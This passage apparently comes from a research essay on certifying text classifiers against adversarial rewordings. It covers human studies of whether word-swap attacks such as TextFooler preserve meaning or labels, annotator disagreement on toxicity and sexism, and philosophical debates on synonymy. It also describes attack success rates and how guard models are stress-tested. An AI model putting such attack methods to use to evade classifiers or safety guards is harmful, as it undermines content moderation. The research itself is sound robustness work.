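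Two further results suggest that sentiment labels are steadier than ratings of meaning. Texts with more changed words got lower meaning ratings, but the number of changed words had no measurable effect on the labels. Native speakers also gave lower meaning ratings than people with limited working proficiency in English, but proficiency made no difference to the labels. This may be because a reader needs only one or two clear words of praise to call a review positive, whereas every changed word could change the meaning. However, participants answered the two questions about different texts, and the survey reports averages over many texts, so it doesn't measure how often two readers of the same text agreed.

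### The wording of the meaning question

People's judgments about whether a rewording keeps the meaning depend heavily on how researchers ask. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, note that earlier studies often asked people only how "similar" two texts were. A reader may call "The film was good" and "The film was not good" similar because they differ by a single word. Morris and colleagues instead asked people to rate their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and proposed an average rating of 4 as the minimum for a meaning-preserving change.

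Neither attack they tested reached it. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those from the original attack by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70. The latter attack scored badly on meaning even though Alzantot and colleagues' own judges had found that the altered texts kept their labels.

Morris and colleagues also ran a grammar checker, which found that 50% of TextFooler's altered texts and 32% of the other attack's had more errors than the originals. In one case, "A grating, emaciated flick" became "A grates, lanky flick". A reader can probably still tell that this is a complaint, but it is hard to say whether an ungrammatical sentence means the same as a grammatical one.

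They then tightened TextFooler's rules until people accepted the results. They raised the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, on a scale where 1 means two word vectors point in the same direction. They also set a minimum of 0.98 for whole sentences and rejected changes that introduced grammatical errors. The average meaning rating rose from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDB and from 3.05 to 3.94 on Yelp, but the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. Stricter lists can come close to what people accept as the same meaning, but they leave an attacker far fewer texts to try, so a certificate for such lists should be easier to obtain but would cover much less.

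Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, asked five annotators, all fluent in English, to score whether pairs of texts had a "similar meaning" from 1 to 4. A pair passed if its average score was at least 2.5. They report that up to 70% of altered texts failed, but their Yelp figures imply a higher rate. With its usual sentence filter, TextFooler fooled the classifier on 90.5% of Yelp reviews, but the estimated rate fell to 7.2% when only texts that passed the annotators' test counted, so about 92% of the texts that fooled the classifier failed that test. On Rotten Tomatoes, about 57% failed. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, which used both datasets, people gave 85.9% of TextFooler's texts the expected label.

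The pass mark also affects these figures. Suppose five annotators give scores of 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1, where 3 means "agree". Three of the five think the meanings are similar, but the average is 2.4, so the pair fails. If the annotator who gave a 2 had given a 3, the average would be 2.6 and the pair would pass. A majority vote would pass it in both cases.

People's judgements of meaning can be much further apart than this. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 500 pairs of Quora questions, in which the same four annotators rated every pair from −5 to 5 for how closely the questions paraphrase each other. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", the ratings were −3, −1, 4 and 5, so their average of 1.25 doesn't describe any annotator's view. The low ratings make sense because someone can see a spacecraft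 without seeing who is inside, and the high ones make sense if both questions are ways of asking about encounters with aliens.

### Whose label counts?

The same annotators might have agreed about whether the alien questions were polite, but people also disagree about labels when a task requires more judgement. Researchers usually settle these disagreements by majority vote and treat the result as the correct label.

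Suppose that ten people judge a comment, and its label is "toxic" if more than half of them call it toxic and "harmless" otherwise. Six call it toxic, so its label is "toxic". If one of those six changes their mind because of a rewording, the vote becomes five to five and the label becomes "harmless". The rewording then counts as label-flipping, even though nine of the ten people gave the same answer both times.

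A stricter threshold avoids some of these flips by leaving close cases without a label. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, required 70% agreement before counting an altered digit as having a new label. Another option is to keep the label distribution (the share of people who chose each label) and measure how much a rewording changes it. The table shows how the three approaches treat three invented rewordings.

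| Votes for "toxic" before and after | More than half decides | 70% must agree | Change in distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10, then 5 of 10 | toxic, then harmless | no label, then no label | 10 points |
| 10 of 10, then 6 of 10 | toxic, then toxic | toxic, then no label | 40 points |
| 8 of 10, then 3 of 10 | toxic, then harmless | toxic, then harmless | 50 points |

By majority vote, the rewording that changed one person's mind flips the label, while the one that changed four people's minds preserves it. Comparing label distributions more sensibly treats the second rewording as the larger change, but whoever states the guarantee must then choose how large a shift to allow.

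Close votes can also flip a label when the text hasn't changed. Suppose 60% of all possible annotators would call a comment toxic. A randomly chosen panel of ten would then label it toxic 63% of the time, so two such panels would disagree about the same text 46% of the time. If 90% would call it toxic, two panels would disagree less than 1% of the time. A study that sends originals to one panel and rewordings to another will therefore find many label flips among contested texts, even if the rewordings are harmless. It needs a control group of unaltered texts, like the originals in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues.

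Contested texts can be common. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of each dialect label its comments as sexist or not. The speakers labeling a comment split two to one on 34.1% of the comments. On each of those, the majority label would flip if either person in the majority changed their vote.

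Carelessness explains only part of this. When annotators saw 96 of the comments again in a later session, they repeated their own earlier label 93.4% of the time on average. If slips are random, that rate implies that each annotator slips on about 3.4% of comments. Three people with identical views who slipped that often would split on about 10% of comments, far fewer than 34.1%. The annotators also seem to have had different standards. One of the Moroccan annotators called 33% of the comments sexist and another 55%, although every annotator in the study was at least 95% accurate on clear test cases. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, cited by Bazaid and Zubiaga, found that disagreement about entailment persists as researchers collect more ratings, so more annotators would give a better estimate of the split without removing it.

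For hate speech, *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) lists sources of disagreement including sarcasm, unclear pronouns and phrases that are acceptable in some groups but offensive in others. In such cases, the majority label depends partly on who is on the panel. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models generally agree more closely with the majority label of three human coders than with the individual coders. The paper notes that this doesn't make the majority label more accurate, since a vote can override an equally defensible minority reading.

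Overall measures of disagreement are more stable than individual labels. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), 21 annotators judged whether a statement follows from another sentence or from a picture, with five votes per item. Removing one vote from every item left the overall results stable. But certified accuracy compares a classifier's outputs with each text's label, so it depends on the less stable individual labels.

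One could limit a guarantee to texts on which people agree, but models are not yet good at identifying those texts. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained classifiers on the majority label, on the distribution of votes, and on each annotator's votes separately. Training on the distribution brought predictions closer to the annotators' votes on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. Neither this method nor training on each annotator's votes could reliably predict which comments would divide people. For now, anyone who wants to leave out contested texts needs several people to label each one.

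### Swapping one group for another

Replacing one religious or ethnic group with another changes a text's meaning but often should not change its label, as with the gender swaps of Li and colleagues. For example, a moderator who deletes a comment about Christians should usually delete the same comment about Muslims. Whether a swap should keep the label depends on the task. Two biographies that differ only in gender may deserve the same treatment from an employer but not from a dating site.

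In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) made such pairs by changing the group mentioned in online comments, from men to women, Christians to Muslims or black people to white people, or the reverse. They made 240 pairs with word lists, 240 with a program trained to rewrite mentions of groups, and 240 with the language model GPT-3. Nine crowdworkers in the United States judged whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment in each pair but keep the other. They could answer that this would be unfair whichever comment was deleted, unfair only if a particular one was deleted, or acceptable either way.

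Workers favoured equal treatment in 83.2% to 85.9% of individual answers, depending on how the pairs were made, and in 93.7% to 97.5% of majority votes. The majority votes therefore left out much of the disagreement, which was not spread evenly across pairs. If every answer about a GPT-3 pair had had the same 83.2% chance of favouring equal treatment, about 99% of the majority votes would have favoured it. Only 93.7% did, which suggests that workers saw a real difference between the comments in some pairs.

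Agreement was lower for a more varied sample. Dorner and colleagues drew 500 pairs at random from a larger pool that included swaps across categories, such as from a gender to a religion. They asked five workers per pair what the average American would think. Equal treatment was favoured in 70.9% of answers, and by the majority of workers for 78.8% of pairs. Separately, they picked 500 pairs for which one worker had favoured equal treatment and a classifier trained on such judgements had predicted the same answer with low confidence. Two more workers judged each pair, and for 47% of the pairs both disagreed with the first. These pairs were deliberately doubtful, but the results show that one person's judgement can be weak evidence of what others think.

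Some swaps should change the label. "I don't like this movie. It is so old" is harmless, but replacing "old" with "gay" turns it into a slur. When a comment that begins "You boys don't go fishing" was changed to "You Hindus don't go fishing", many workers did not want the two versions treated the same, because the new one can sound like mockery of a religion. Swaps based on word lists also changed "White House" to "black house", and most workers did not think fairness required treating such pairs the same.

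Including bad pairs can make a classifier less accurate. In one test, Dorner and colleagues added 10,000 pairs that each combined a toxic comment with an unrelated harmless one, then trained a toxicity classifier to give the same output for both comments in every pair. Its average accuracy over the two classes fell from 85.9% to 71.1%, although the results varied widely between training runs. Filtering the pairs with a classifier trained on the workers' judgements raised it to 79.3%. A loose synonym list can cause the same excessive invariance, though it swaps synonyms rather than group terms.

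Two language models disagreed about these swaps even more than the crowdworkers did. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) tested whether toxicity probes, simple programs that read toxicity from a language model's internal state, also react to the group mentioned. Klein took 762 comments and replaced terms for Muslims or LGBTQ people with terms for Christians or straight people. The two models then judged whether the toxicity had stayed the same. Qwen3-32B rated it unchanged in only 45% of the pairs, while gpt-oss-120b rated it unchanged in all of them.

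The lower figure is probably too low. No people labelled the toxicity swaps, but it would be surprising if none of the 762 had changed the correct label. But Qwen3-32B also marked toxicity as changed in 12% of control pairs, where the only edit replaced a neutral word with a synonym. On restaurant reviews, which had human labels, it often marked sentiment as changed when people saw no change. It matched the human majority on 77% to 84% of pairs, compared with 92% for gpt-oss-120b.

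Both judges did agree that most of the swaps changed something important besides the group. Qwen3-32B reported a major additional change in meaning for 72% of pairs and gpt-oss-120b for 62%. Klein explains that a swap often alters a claim about the group, as in a comment about a baker who "discriminated against the gay couple". If the couple becomes straight, the comment describes a different event and loses its connection to a well-known dispute. By gpt-oss-120b's judgments, then, most of the swaps kept the label but changed the meaning.

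These results also cast doubt on other figures from a single model judge, such as the finding in *perturber* that 74% of word-level changes kept the meaning. When Klein's judges assessed edits that replaced neutral words with synonyms, the Qwen models accepted 44% to 72% of them, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-120b accepted 88% to 97%. Part of the gap arose because the Qwen models more often flagged edits for making the text less fluent.

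### Are labels more stable, or only easier to collect?

Labels do seem more stable for the sentiment of a short review. Klein used restaurant reviews with five human labels for each aspect, such as the food or the service. For 90% to 91% of pairs, one worker's labels matched the majority of the other four on whether an edit had changed the sentiment about an aspect. In the other studies, ratings of meaning varied with the wording of the question, the number of changed words and the reader's command of English.

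However, people agree more on labels partly because there are fewer options. Two people who answer at random agree half the time if there are two labels, but only a quarter of the time on a four-point scale. A yes-or-no question about meaning would also produce more agreement than a scale from −5 to 5, because people who would choose different points on the scale could still give the same answer.

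The study by Dorner and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison, since the same workers answered questions about both equal treatment and meaning for the same pairs. For meaning, they judged whether the two comments had almost the same content apart from the group.

| How the pairs were made | Equal treatment required | Content otherwise almost the same |
|---|---|---|
| Word lists | 85.9% | 88.1% |
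| Trained rewriting program | 85.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-3 | 83.2% | 78.4% |

For toxicity, at least, there is little sign that people agree more easily on whether two comments deserve the same label than on whether they have the same content. If labels were generally much more stable than content, answers about treatment should have been clearly more uniform than answers about content. They were somewhat more uniform for the two kinds of machine rewriting and slightly less uniform for word lists. Some of the lower figures for content may also be due to people correctly noticing that the programs had changed something else.

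How much people agree on labels therefore seems to depend on the task. Two-way sentiment is easy because a reader can ignore most of a review and still label it correctly. Sexism and toxicity are harder because people apply different standards, even when asked only for a label.

For most tasks, though, labels are easier to collect than judgements about meaning. An annotator reads only one text and doesn't have to decide how much difference in meaning is too much. The original usually comes with a label, so researchers only have to label the rewordings. But they have to relabel them for every task, whereas they can reuse judgements about meaning wherever the label depends only on meaning.

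## Does fixing a task remove the problem of synonymy?

A guarantee about meaning requires that any two texts either mean the same or don't. Around 1950, several philosophers argued that nobody had explained sameness of meaning without presupposing it. A guarantee about labels seems to avoid this difficulty because it depends only on the answers to one question, such as "Is this comment toxic?", and anyone can ask people that question. Whether it does avoid it depends on what the philosophers objected to. They weren't writing about classifiers, so applying their arguments to robustness guarantees goes beyond what they claimed.

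### Quine and Goodman against synonymy

Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, attacked the idea that some statements are true purely because of what their words mean. "No unmarried man is married" is a truth of logic and stays true however one reinterprets "man" and "married". "No bachelor is married" becomes a truth of logic only if one replaces "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man". Anyone who calls the second sentence true by meaning therefore has to explain what makes two expressions synonyms.

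A dictionary can't explain what synonymy is. As Quine points out, a lexicographer who defines "bachelor" as "unmarried man" is reporting that people already use the two expressions alike. WordNet and the other word lists from which researchers build perturbation sets likewise only record judgements of synonymy, or patterns of use that resemble it.

A more promising idea is that two expressions are synonyms if swapping one for the other never turns a true sentence into a false one. Quine excludes words inside quotation marks from this test, because replacing "bachelor" with "unmarried man" makes "'Bachelor' has less than ten letters" false. He also ignores poetic quality and associations, because no two expressions match in those respects.

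The remaining difficulty is that the strictness of the test depends on what else the language can express. Quine supposes that "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are true of exactly the same animals, or, in philosophers' terms, have the same extension. In a language that can only describe which things have which properties, swapping these phrases never makes a true sentence false, although they differ in meaning. Adding the word "necessarily" would separate them, because it is necessarily true that every creature with a heart has a heart, but not that every creature with a heart has a kidney. However, "necessarily" separates them in the right way only if it means something like "true by virtue of meaning", which is what the test was supposed to explain.

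Quine concludes that interchangeability has no meaning until someone specifies the language. He also concedes that having the same extension is close enough to synonymy for most purposes, which matters for label guarantees.

Nelson Goodman went further in "On Likeness of Meaning" (1949). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* quotes a 1947 letter in which he told Quine and Morton White that he couldn't even apply the term "analytic" (true by virtue of meaning) to particular sentences. His own account uses only extensions. "Unicorn" and "centaur" have the same extension, because neither is true of anything, but "unicorn picture" and "centaur picture" are true of different pictures. Goodman therefore counts two terms as having the same meaning only if they have the same extension and all their corresponding compounds do too.

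By this standard, no two different terms have the same meaning. The phrase "is a bachelor but not an unmarried man" counts as a description of a bachelor, though an impossible one, but not as a description of an unmarried man. Anyone can construct a similar phrase for any pair of terms. Goodman accepted the result and treated likeness of meaning as a matter of degree. Two terms are more alike in meaning if only contrived compounds separate them, as with "bachelor" and "unmarried man", than if ordinary ones do.

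If Goodman was right, a perturbation set limited to exact synonyms of a text would contain only the text itself. So a guarantee about meaning would have to allow some difference, and it is hard to see how anyone could decide how much without considering what the texts are for.

### Testing meaning by asking people

In *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, Carnap (1955) argues against Quine that linguists can test claims about meaning as they test any other claim about how people speak. He imagines two linguists who study the German of a speaker named Karl. They agree about every actual thing that Karl calls a "Pferd", but one translates the word as "horse" and the other as "horse or unicorn". Since there are no unicorns, no animal Karl meets could show which of them is right.

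Carnap recommends describing a unicorn to Karl, or showing him a picture of one, and asking whether he would call it a "Pferd". His answer supports one of two translations of the word. The meaning of a word for a speaker is then, roughly, the condition a thing must satisfy for the speaker to apply the word to it, whether or not such a thing exists. Two expressions are synonymous for a speaker if they have the same condition.

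Carnap acknowledges a limit to the method. Karl can easily tell humans from the other animals now living on earth, but he may have no answer if the linguist describes a creature halfway between a human and a dog, because he has never had to decide. His word for humans is vague over a wide range of cases, which doesn't bother him because they hardly ever matter to him.

Carnap also considers a robot that uses language. An investigator could question it as the linguist questions Karl, but with a detailed blueprint could also calculate how it would answer without presenting every case. A robustness certificate is a calculation of this kind. It can prove how the classifier will label texts, but nobody has a blueprint of the annotators, so the classifier's labels can be compared only with the answers people have given so far.

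By 1960, Quine had developed a behavioural test of his own. He imagined a linguist who asks a speaker to accept or reject a sentence after various experiences, such as seeing a rabbit run past. The sentence's stimulus meaning consists of the experiences that would prompt the speaker to accept it and those that would prompt rejection. Two sentences are stimulus-synonymous for a speaker if they have the same stimulus meaning.

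The test works best when applied to one speaker at a time. If someone points at a passer-by and asks "Bachelor?", two speakers who know different people will often answer differently. But each will give the same answer to "Unmarried man?" as to "Bachelor?". Quine was therefore willing to call two such sentences stimulus-synonymous for a whole community if they are stimulus-synonymous for nearly every member.

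Shared knowledge can make stimulus synonymy a misleading test of whether two terms mean the same thing. An old American coin has a Native American's head on one side and a buffalo on the other, and people called it both an "Indian nickel" and a "buffalo nickel". The names are stimulus-synonymous for an expert, who accepts them on exactly the same occasions, but only because of what the expert knows about coins. The expert would dismiss a coin with the head but no buffalo as a fake, while a beginner who saw it might conclude that there are two kinds of Indian nickel. Checking many speakers removes the effect of one person's knowledge, but not of knowledge that everyone shares. Quine doubted that any experiment could separate such knowledge from knowledge of meaning, and he regarded stimulus synonymy as a substitute for the ordinary notion of synonymy.

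### Replacing the question

Carnap also dealt with unclear concepts by explication, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* describes as replacing a concept with a more exact one for a particular purpose. One first uses examples to clarify which uses of the old concept matter. The replacement should be exact, similar to the old concept in those uses, fruitful for further work and as simple as the other three aims allow.

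A replacement concept can be less similar to the everyday one if that serves the other aims. The everyday word "fish" once covered whales, but biologists stopped classifying them as fish because a concept that excluded them was more useful. A concept can also have several replacements for different purposes, and none of them is the correct one.

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that this changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap replied that many philosophical problems result from the imprecision of ordinary language, and that nothing of value is lost if such a problem disappears once stated precisely.

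In 1951, Quine doubted that explication could help with synonymy. He argued that the new concept has to agree in meaning with the one it replaces wherever the old concept was already clear, so every explication depends on sameness of meaning somewhere. By 1960 he had dropped this requirement and asked only that the new concept serve the useful functions of the old one.

His model was the ordered pair, which mathematicians use to treat two things, in a fixed order, as one. They require only that two pairs are equal only if their first members are equal and their second members are equal. For whole numbers, one can replace the pair (a, b) with the single number 2^a × 3^b. The pair (3, 1) becomes 8 × 3 = 24, while (1, 3) becomes 2 × 27 = 54, and no two pairs produce the same number. The formula 3^a × 2^b works just as well, though it turns (3, 1) into 54. It would be pointless to ask which formula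 reveals what an ordered pair really is, because both meet the one requirement and their other properties don't matter.

### What fixing a task achieves

Similarly, a certificate for a toxicity filter only requires the filter to give two comments the same answer when the correct answer to "Is this comment toxic?" is the same for both. Once this question is fixed, most of the philosophers' difficulties with synonymy look much less serious.

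Fixing a task meets Quine's demand for a specified language by providing a very small one. Its only context is "The comment '…' is toxic", and two comments are interchangeable if swapping one for the other doesn't change whether that sentence is true. Quine excluded contexts with quotation marks from his test, but including one is an advantage here because a label applies to a text as written. "Kids" and "children" can differ in a formality task and be interchangeable in a toxicity task, without either result being an exception.

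Quine's objection that two phrases can have the same extension by accident, as in the case of the heart and the kidney, is also harmless here. A moderator needs two comments to deserve the same label, but doesn't need to know whether that is because of their meanings or because of some fact about the world. Quine's concession about most purposes seems to cover moderation.

Carnap's unicorn raises a problem about things that can't be shown to anyone because they don't exist. But a program can easily write out any text in a perturbation set for an annotator to read, so the annotator never has to imagine a possible case. With word lists, the set is also finite, so whether it preserves the label depends on a fixed number of texts, all of which are available for testing.

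Once the task is fixed, even Goodman's compounds are mostly not a problem. Swapping the terms in "He is a bachelor but not an unmarried man" produces "He is an unmarried man but not a bachelor". Both sentences are contradictory, but neither is toxic, so the compound gives no reason to exclude the swap from a toxicity filter's perturbation set, even if it shows that the terms differ in meaning. Some compounds do matter, such as "It's a movie, not a film" in a review, but only because swapping the two words changes the label.

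Collecting labels also resembles Quine's behavioural test, but the two establish different things. Quine compared two sentences over all the experiences that might prompt someone to accept or reject them. An annotation project asks one question throughout and varies the comments instead of the experiences. "Thanks, that fixed it" and "The match starts at eight" both prompt the answer "no" to "Is this toxic?", just as two different rabbits both prompt "yes" to "Rabbit?". Sharing an answer doesn't make the comments synonymous. The label-preserving set of a harmless comment is the set of comments that prompt a "no". Someone who rejects all talk of meanings could accept such a set, since it depends only on what people answer.

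Quine's account also helps explain why annotators agree much more on some tasks than on others. He called a sentence more observational the more similarly different speakers respond to it. "Red" is highly observational, but "Bachelor" isn't, because the answer depends on what each speaker knows about the person. "Is this review positive?" seems closer to "red", at least for short reviews. "Is this toxic?" is closer to "bachelor", because the answer can depend on whether an annotator recognises a slur or knows who is being mocked.

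As an explication, label preservation replaces "means the same" with something like "gets the same majority label from this panel under these instructions". The replacement is simple and fairly exact. It is also fruitful, since certified accuracy and the theorems of Suggala and colleagues depend on comparing labels. But it is not at all similar to the old concept, because it makes all harmless comments equivalent. Carnap allowed large differences between a concept and its replacement, but this difference is far larger than the one in his example of redefining "fish" to exclude whales.

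Strawson's complaint that the subject has changed therefore seems fair as a description, but for a single classifier the change does no harm. The guarantee used sameness of meaning only to determine when the answer should stay the same, and sameness of label determines that more directly. Quine's ordered pair is the better comparison, because there too the replacement has to meet only one requirement. The argument gets weaker as the number of tasks grows, since the set of allowed changes then shrinks towards those that preserve meaning.

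### Can annotators share a question without sharing its meaning?

One objection is that the labels are comparable only if the annotators understand the question, which they receive as written instructions, in the same way. Two annotators might label the same hundred training examples identically and still follow different rules, just as Carnap's linguists could agree about every horse and disagree about unicorns. If the labelling oracle is the rule that the instructions express, its definition still appears to depend on a shared meaning.

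One reply is that agreement in practice is enough. If two annotators give the same answer to every comment that arrives, the guarantee doesn't depend on whether they have the same rule in mind. Quine's linguist was in a worse position, since he couldn't even assume which of the speaker's words meant "yes". He had to guess, then keep or drop the guess depending on how well it worked. Similarly, when annotators disagree, the manager of an annotation project adds a rule or an example and checks whether they then agree more often.

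In a passage added to a later version of his essay, Quine himself allows that rules of meaning make sense relative to a particular project of teaching people when sentences are true. An annotation guide is part of such a project. It can stipulate that any comment wishing someone dead is toxic, and annotators can then treat this as true by definition, without anyone having to show that it was already part of the meaning of "toxic".

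This reply works well for ordinary comments but less well for the texts in a perturbation set. Many of those resemble "A grates, lanky flick", the garbled review produced by one of the attacks that Morris and colleagues tested. The guide probably has no rule for such texts, and annotators have little experience of them. They may have no settled answer, just as Karl had none for the creature that is half human and half dog. Karl could ignore the gap because he was never going to meet such a creature, but an attacker looks for texts that the classifier handles badly, which are likely to include strange ones.

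The manager can close the gap with another rule, for instance that a comment counts as harmless unless four out of five annotators call it toxic. Every text then has a label, but the labels of garbled texts come from the rule rather than from a judgement people would have made anyway. A certificate for such texts proves that the classifier follows a convention. That may be enough for a moderator, though "people would give the same label" suggests a stronger guarantee.

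### Extending labels to texts that nobody reads

An annotator can label any single text in a perturbation set, but the set is too large to label in full. A typical film review has 10^31 variants, and eight billion people each labelling one per second would need about 40 trillion years to label them all.

Labelling a random sample of variants can't establish that all of them keep the original label. If annotators label 300 random variants of a review and none has a new label, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the variants would get one. But 1% of 10^31 variants is 10^29, and an attacker needs only one. So anyone who believes that the whole set preserves the label must be relying on a general rule, such as that replacing "film" with "movie" doesn't affect whether a review is positive. Such a rule extends the labels from the texts that people read to others that are relevantly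 alike. If "relevantly alike" means "alike in meaning", fixing the task hasn't removed the problem of synonymy.

However, the same gap exists for concepts that Quine accepted. Carnap notes that a linguist who knows which animals in one region Karl calls "Hund" can only guess what he would say about animals elsewhere. The guess may be wrong, as any inference from observed to unobserved cases may be in every science, but nobody concludes from this that the extension of a word is an obscure notion.

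The likeness also doesn't have to be likeness of meaning. Any feature will do if it predicts when labels stay the same. Ivgi and Berant, for example, protected the words that a paragraph shares with the question about it, which can be found by matching strings. Even Goodman's letter offers some support. He contrasted "analytic" with "projectible", a term for predicates that one can reasonably extend from observed cases to new ones. In the passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he admits that he can't define projectibility but says he can usually recognise it. Extending labels to unread texts requires only judgements of projectibility, which Goodman, one of the strongest critics of synonymy, thought he could usually make.

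This reply removes the philosophical objection but not the practical one. People who compile swap lists still rely heavily on their sense of which words are synonyms, because it is a good guide to whether a swap will preserve the label. Synonymy is then evidence about labels rather than the standard that the texts have to meet. Evidence can be vague, vary in degree and sometimes mislead without making the target unclear. If "funny" and "strange" seem to be synonyms but swapping them changes a review's label, the pair can be removed from the list. A meaning-preserving target would allow no comparable correction, since the only further evidence would be more judgements of meaning.

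But the evidence still has to support a claim about every text in the set, and the belief that all 10^31 variants deserve the same label is at best a well-supported guess. Label-based sets also remain circular, since making that guess reliable for a long list of swaps comes close to solving the task.

### One toxicity guide in two wordings

The problem of synonymy also returns when someone has to decide whether two sets of instructions define the same task. Suppose annotators label comments for a forum in two rounds. In the first, the guide reads "Mark a comment as toxic if it insults someone." Before the second, an editor changes this to "Mark a comment as toxic if it is abusive towards someone", believing that this says the same thing more clearly. The forum wants to combine the labels from both rounds and keep using a certificate it obtained after the first.

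The table shows how annotators would probably apply the two wordings to four invented comments.

| Comment | "insults someone" | "is abusive towards someone" |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a worthless idiot" | toxic | toxic |
| "Thanks, that fixed it" | harmless | harmless |
| "You sing like a rusty gate" | toxic | harmless |
| "I hope your house burns down" | harmless | toxic |

Someone who thinks that fixing the task removes the problem can point out that the forum doesn't need a theory of meaning to compare the guides, because it can have people label the same comments under both. This is Quine's test in its original form, which checks whether any of many experiences prompts different answers to two sentences, here "This insults someone" and "This is abusive towards someone". The test continues until a comment gets different answers or until it seems unlikely that any will.

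Quine put both sentences to the same speaker. Annotators who label the same comment twice may remember their first answer, so the forum might prefer to give each guide to a separate panel. But two panels often disagree even under identical instructions, so the forum also needs a third panel that uses the old guide. If the majority labels differ between the two guides on 60 of 1,000 ordinary comments, and between the two panels with the old guide on 50, the rewording accounts for about one percentage point of disagreement, which could easily be due to chance. The forum could then reasonably treat the two guides as one task for sorting ordinary comments, without asking whether "insults" and "is abusive towards" are synonyms.

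The opposing view is that this result may be as accidental as the match between hearts and kidneys. Perhaps hardly anyone on the forum teases their friends, so nearly all the insults there are also abusive. If a group of friends joins and starts trading comments like the one about the rusty gate, the two guides will label some comments differently, although neither guide has changed. The finding that the guides agree therefore holds for one population of comments at one time. Similarly, the two names agreed on every coin that Quine's beginner had seen.

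The forum can use Carnap's method to find the difference before the friends arrive, by making up comments and asking for labels. It can also question people directly, as the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess did in questionnaires that Carnap cites with approval. Among other things, he asked whether people could imagine circumstances in which they would accept one of two sentences and reject the other. An annotator asked this about the two guides would probably think of friendly teasing fairly quickly.

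The difference between the guides matters for the certificate even if the population stays the same. Suppose the comment is "You stupid idiot" and the word list allows "silly" in place of "stupid". Under the first guide, both versions are toxic because both are insults, so a filter that provably gives them the same answer is correct. Under the second guide, "You silly idiot" may well be harmless, because people say it affectionately. The same filter would then be excessively invariant, even though the network, the word list and the proof are unchanged.

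The proof remains valid because it concerns only the filter's outputs, but certified accuracy has to be recalculated from the new labels. If it was 70% and the majority label changes for 6% of the test comments, the new figure must lie between 64% and 76%. This calculation uses only the labels of the original comments, so it doesn't show how many variants have changed their label, as "You silly idiot" did.

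The forum therefore has to test reworded comments as well as ordinary ones. Suppose a panel using the old guide and a panel using the new one disagreed on 14% of a sample of variants, while two panels using the old guide disagreed on only 6%. The guides would then be interchangeable for everyday moderation but not for certification. This outcome fits Goodman's view of synonymy, as a matter of degree, better than it fits a yes-or-no relation. How alike the guides need to be depends on what the forum wants to do with the labels.

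The forum could also avoid the comparison by treating each round as a separate task, with its own guide, panel and date, so that the question of whether the guides are synonymous would not arise. But it would have to pay for new labels after every change of wording, and a certificate from the first round would no longer support any claim about the filter's correctness in the second. Most projects will prefer to pool their labels and accept some difference between the guides. Whether that decision is right doesn't depend on a hidden fact about synonymy, but it could prove mistaken if the next batch of labels shows that the two guides disagree more often than the forum assumed.

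## What takes the place of the label when a system answers freely?

Unlike a review classifier, a chatbot has no single task or short list of possible answers. Its input usually states the task as well as the material, as in "Summarise this review in one sentence" followed by the review. The definition of a label-preserving change compares O_T(x) with O_T(x′) for the same task T. If a rewording alters the instruction, the task may change too, and then no single oracle applies to both texts.

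The label could be replaced by A(x), the set of all acceptable responses to a prompt x. A rewording x′ would then be harmless if A(x′) = A(x). For a classifier, A(x) contains only the correct label, so this is the same as requiring that the label not change. For "What is the capital of France?", A(x) contains "Paris", "It's Paris" and any number of longer replies. Nobody can write out such a set. It also depends on tone as well as content, since a joking question calls for a different reply from a formal one.

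A classifier's certificate also requires identical outputs, which is too strict for free-form answers. A chatbot that answers one wording of a question with "Paris" and another with "It's Paris" hasn't made a mistake. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead requires that prompts with the same meaning get answers with the same meaning, and it accepts more variation in summaries and creative writing. But someone then has to judge whether the answers match in meaning, as well as the prompts.

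### Systems that still return a verdict

The label criterion still works for systems that choose from a list, even if the list changes from one input to the next. Decision models receive their instructions and options at run time, but return only a choice, a judgement on whether a statement is true, or a score. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) leave the instructions and options unchanged and edit only the material the model judges, so the edit does not change the task.

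One study checked whether each edit preserved the correct answer by giving the edited task to GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without the reference answer, and requiring both to arrive at that answer. A decision model called Jev gave a wrong answer to at least one edited version of 69.7% of the tasks it had solved in their original form. When only edits that passed the check were counted, the figure was 36.6%. For five other models, it fell from between 39% and 52% to between 12% and 23%.

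The lower figures may not be accurate. The check discards a real failure whenever a harmless edit also causes one of the two checking models to err. It also accepts an edit that changes the correct label if both models miss the change, as language models often do.

For the final benchmark, Lan and colleagues also checked whether edits preserved meaning. GPT-5 compared the original and edited texts and rejected changes to facts, quantities, conditions or intent, even when the labels agreed. People made the final decision on each text edit. The team used only the label check for sensor readings from robot arms and simulated cars, where a slightly different reading is a different fact but may call for the same decision.

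Guard models label another model's answers as safe or unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, want a guard to give the same label to an answer and all its paraphrases. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the paraphrases and then judged whether they kept the original's meaning, but nobody labelled them as safe or unsafe.

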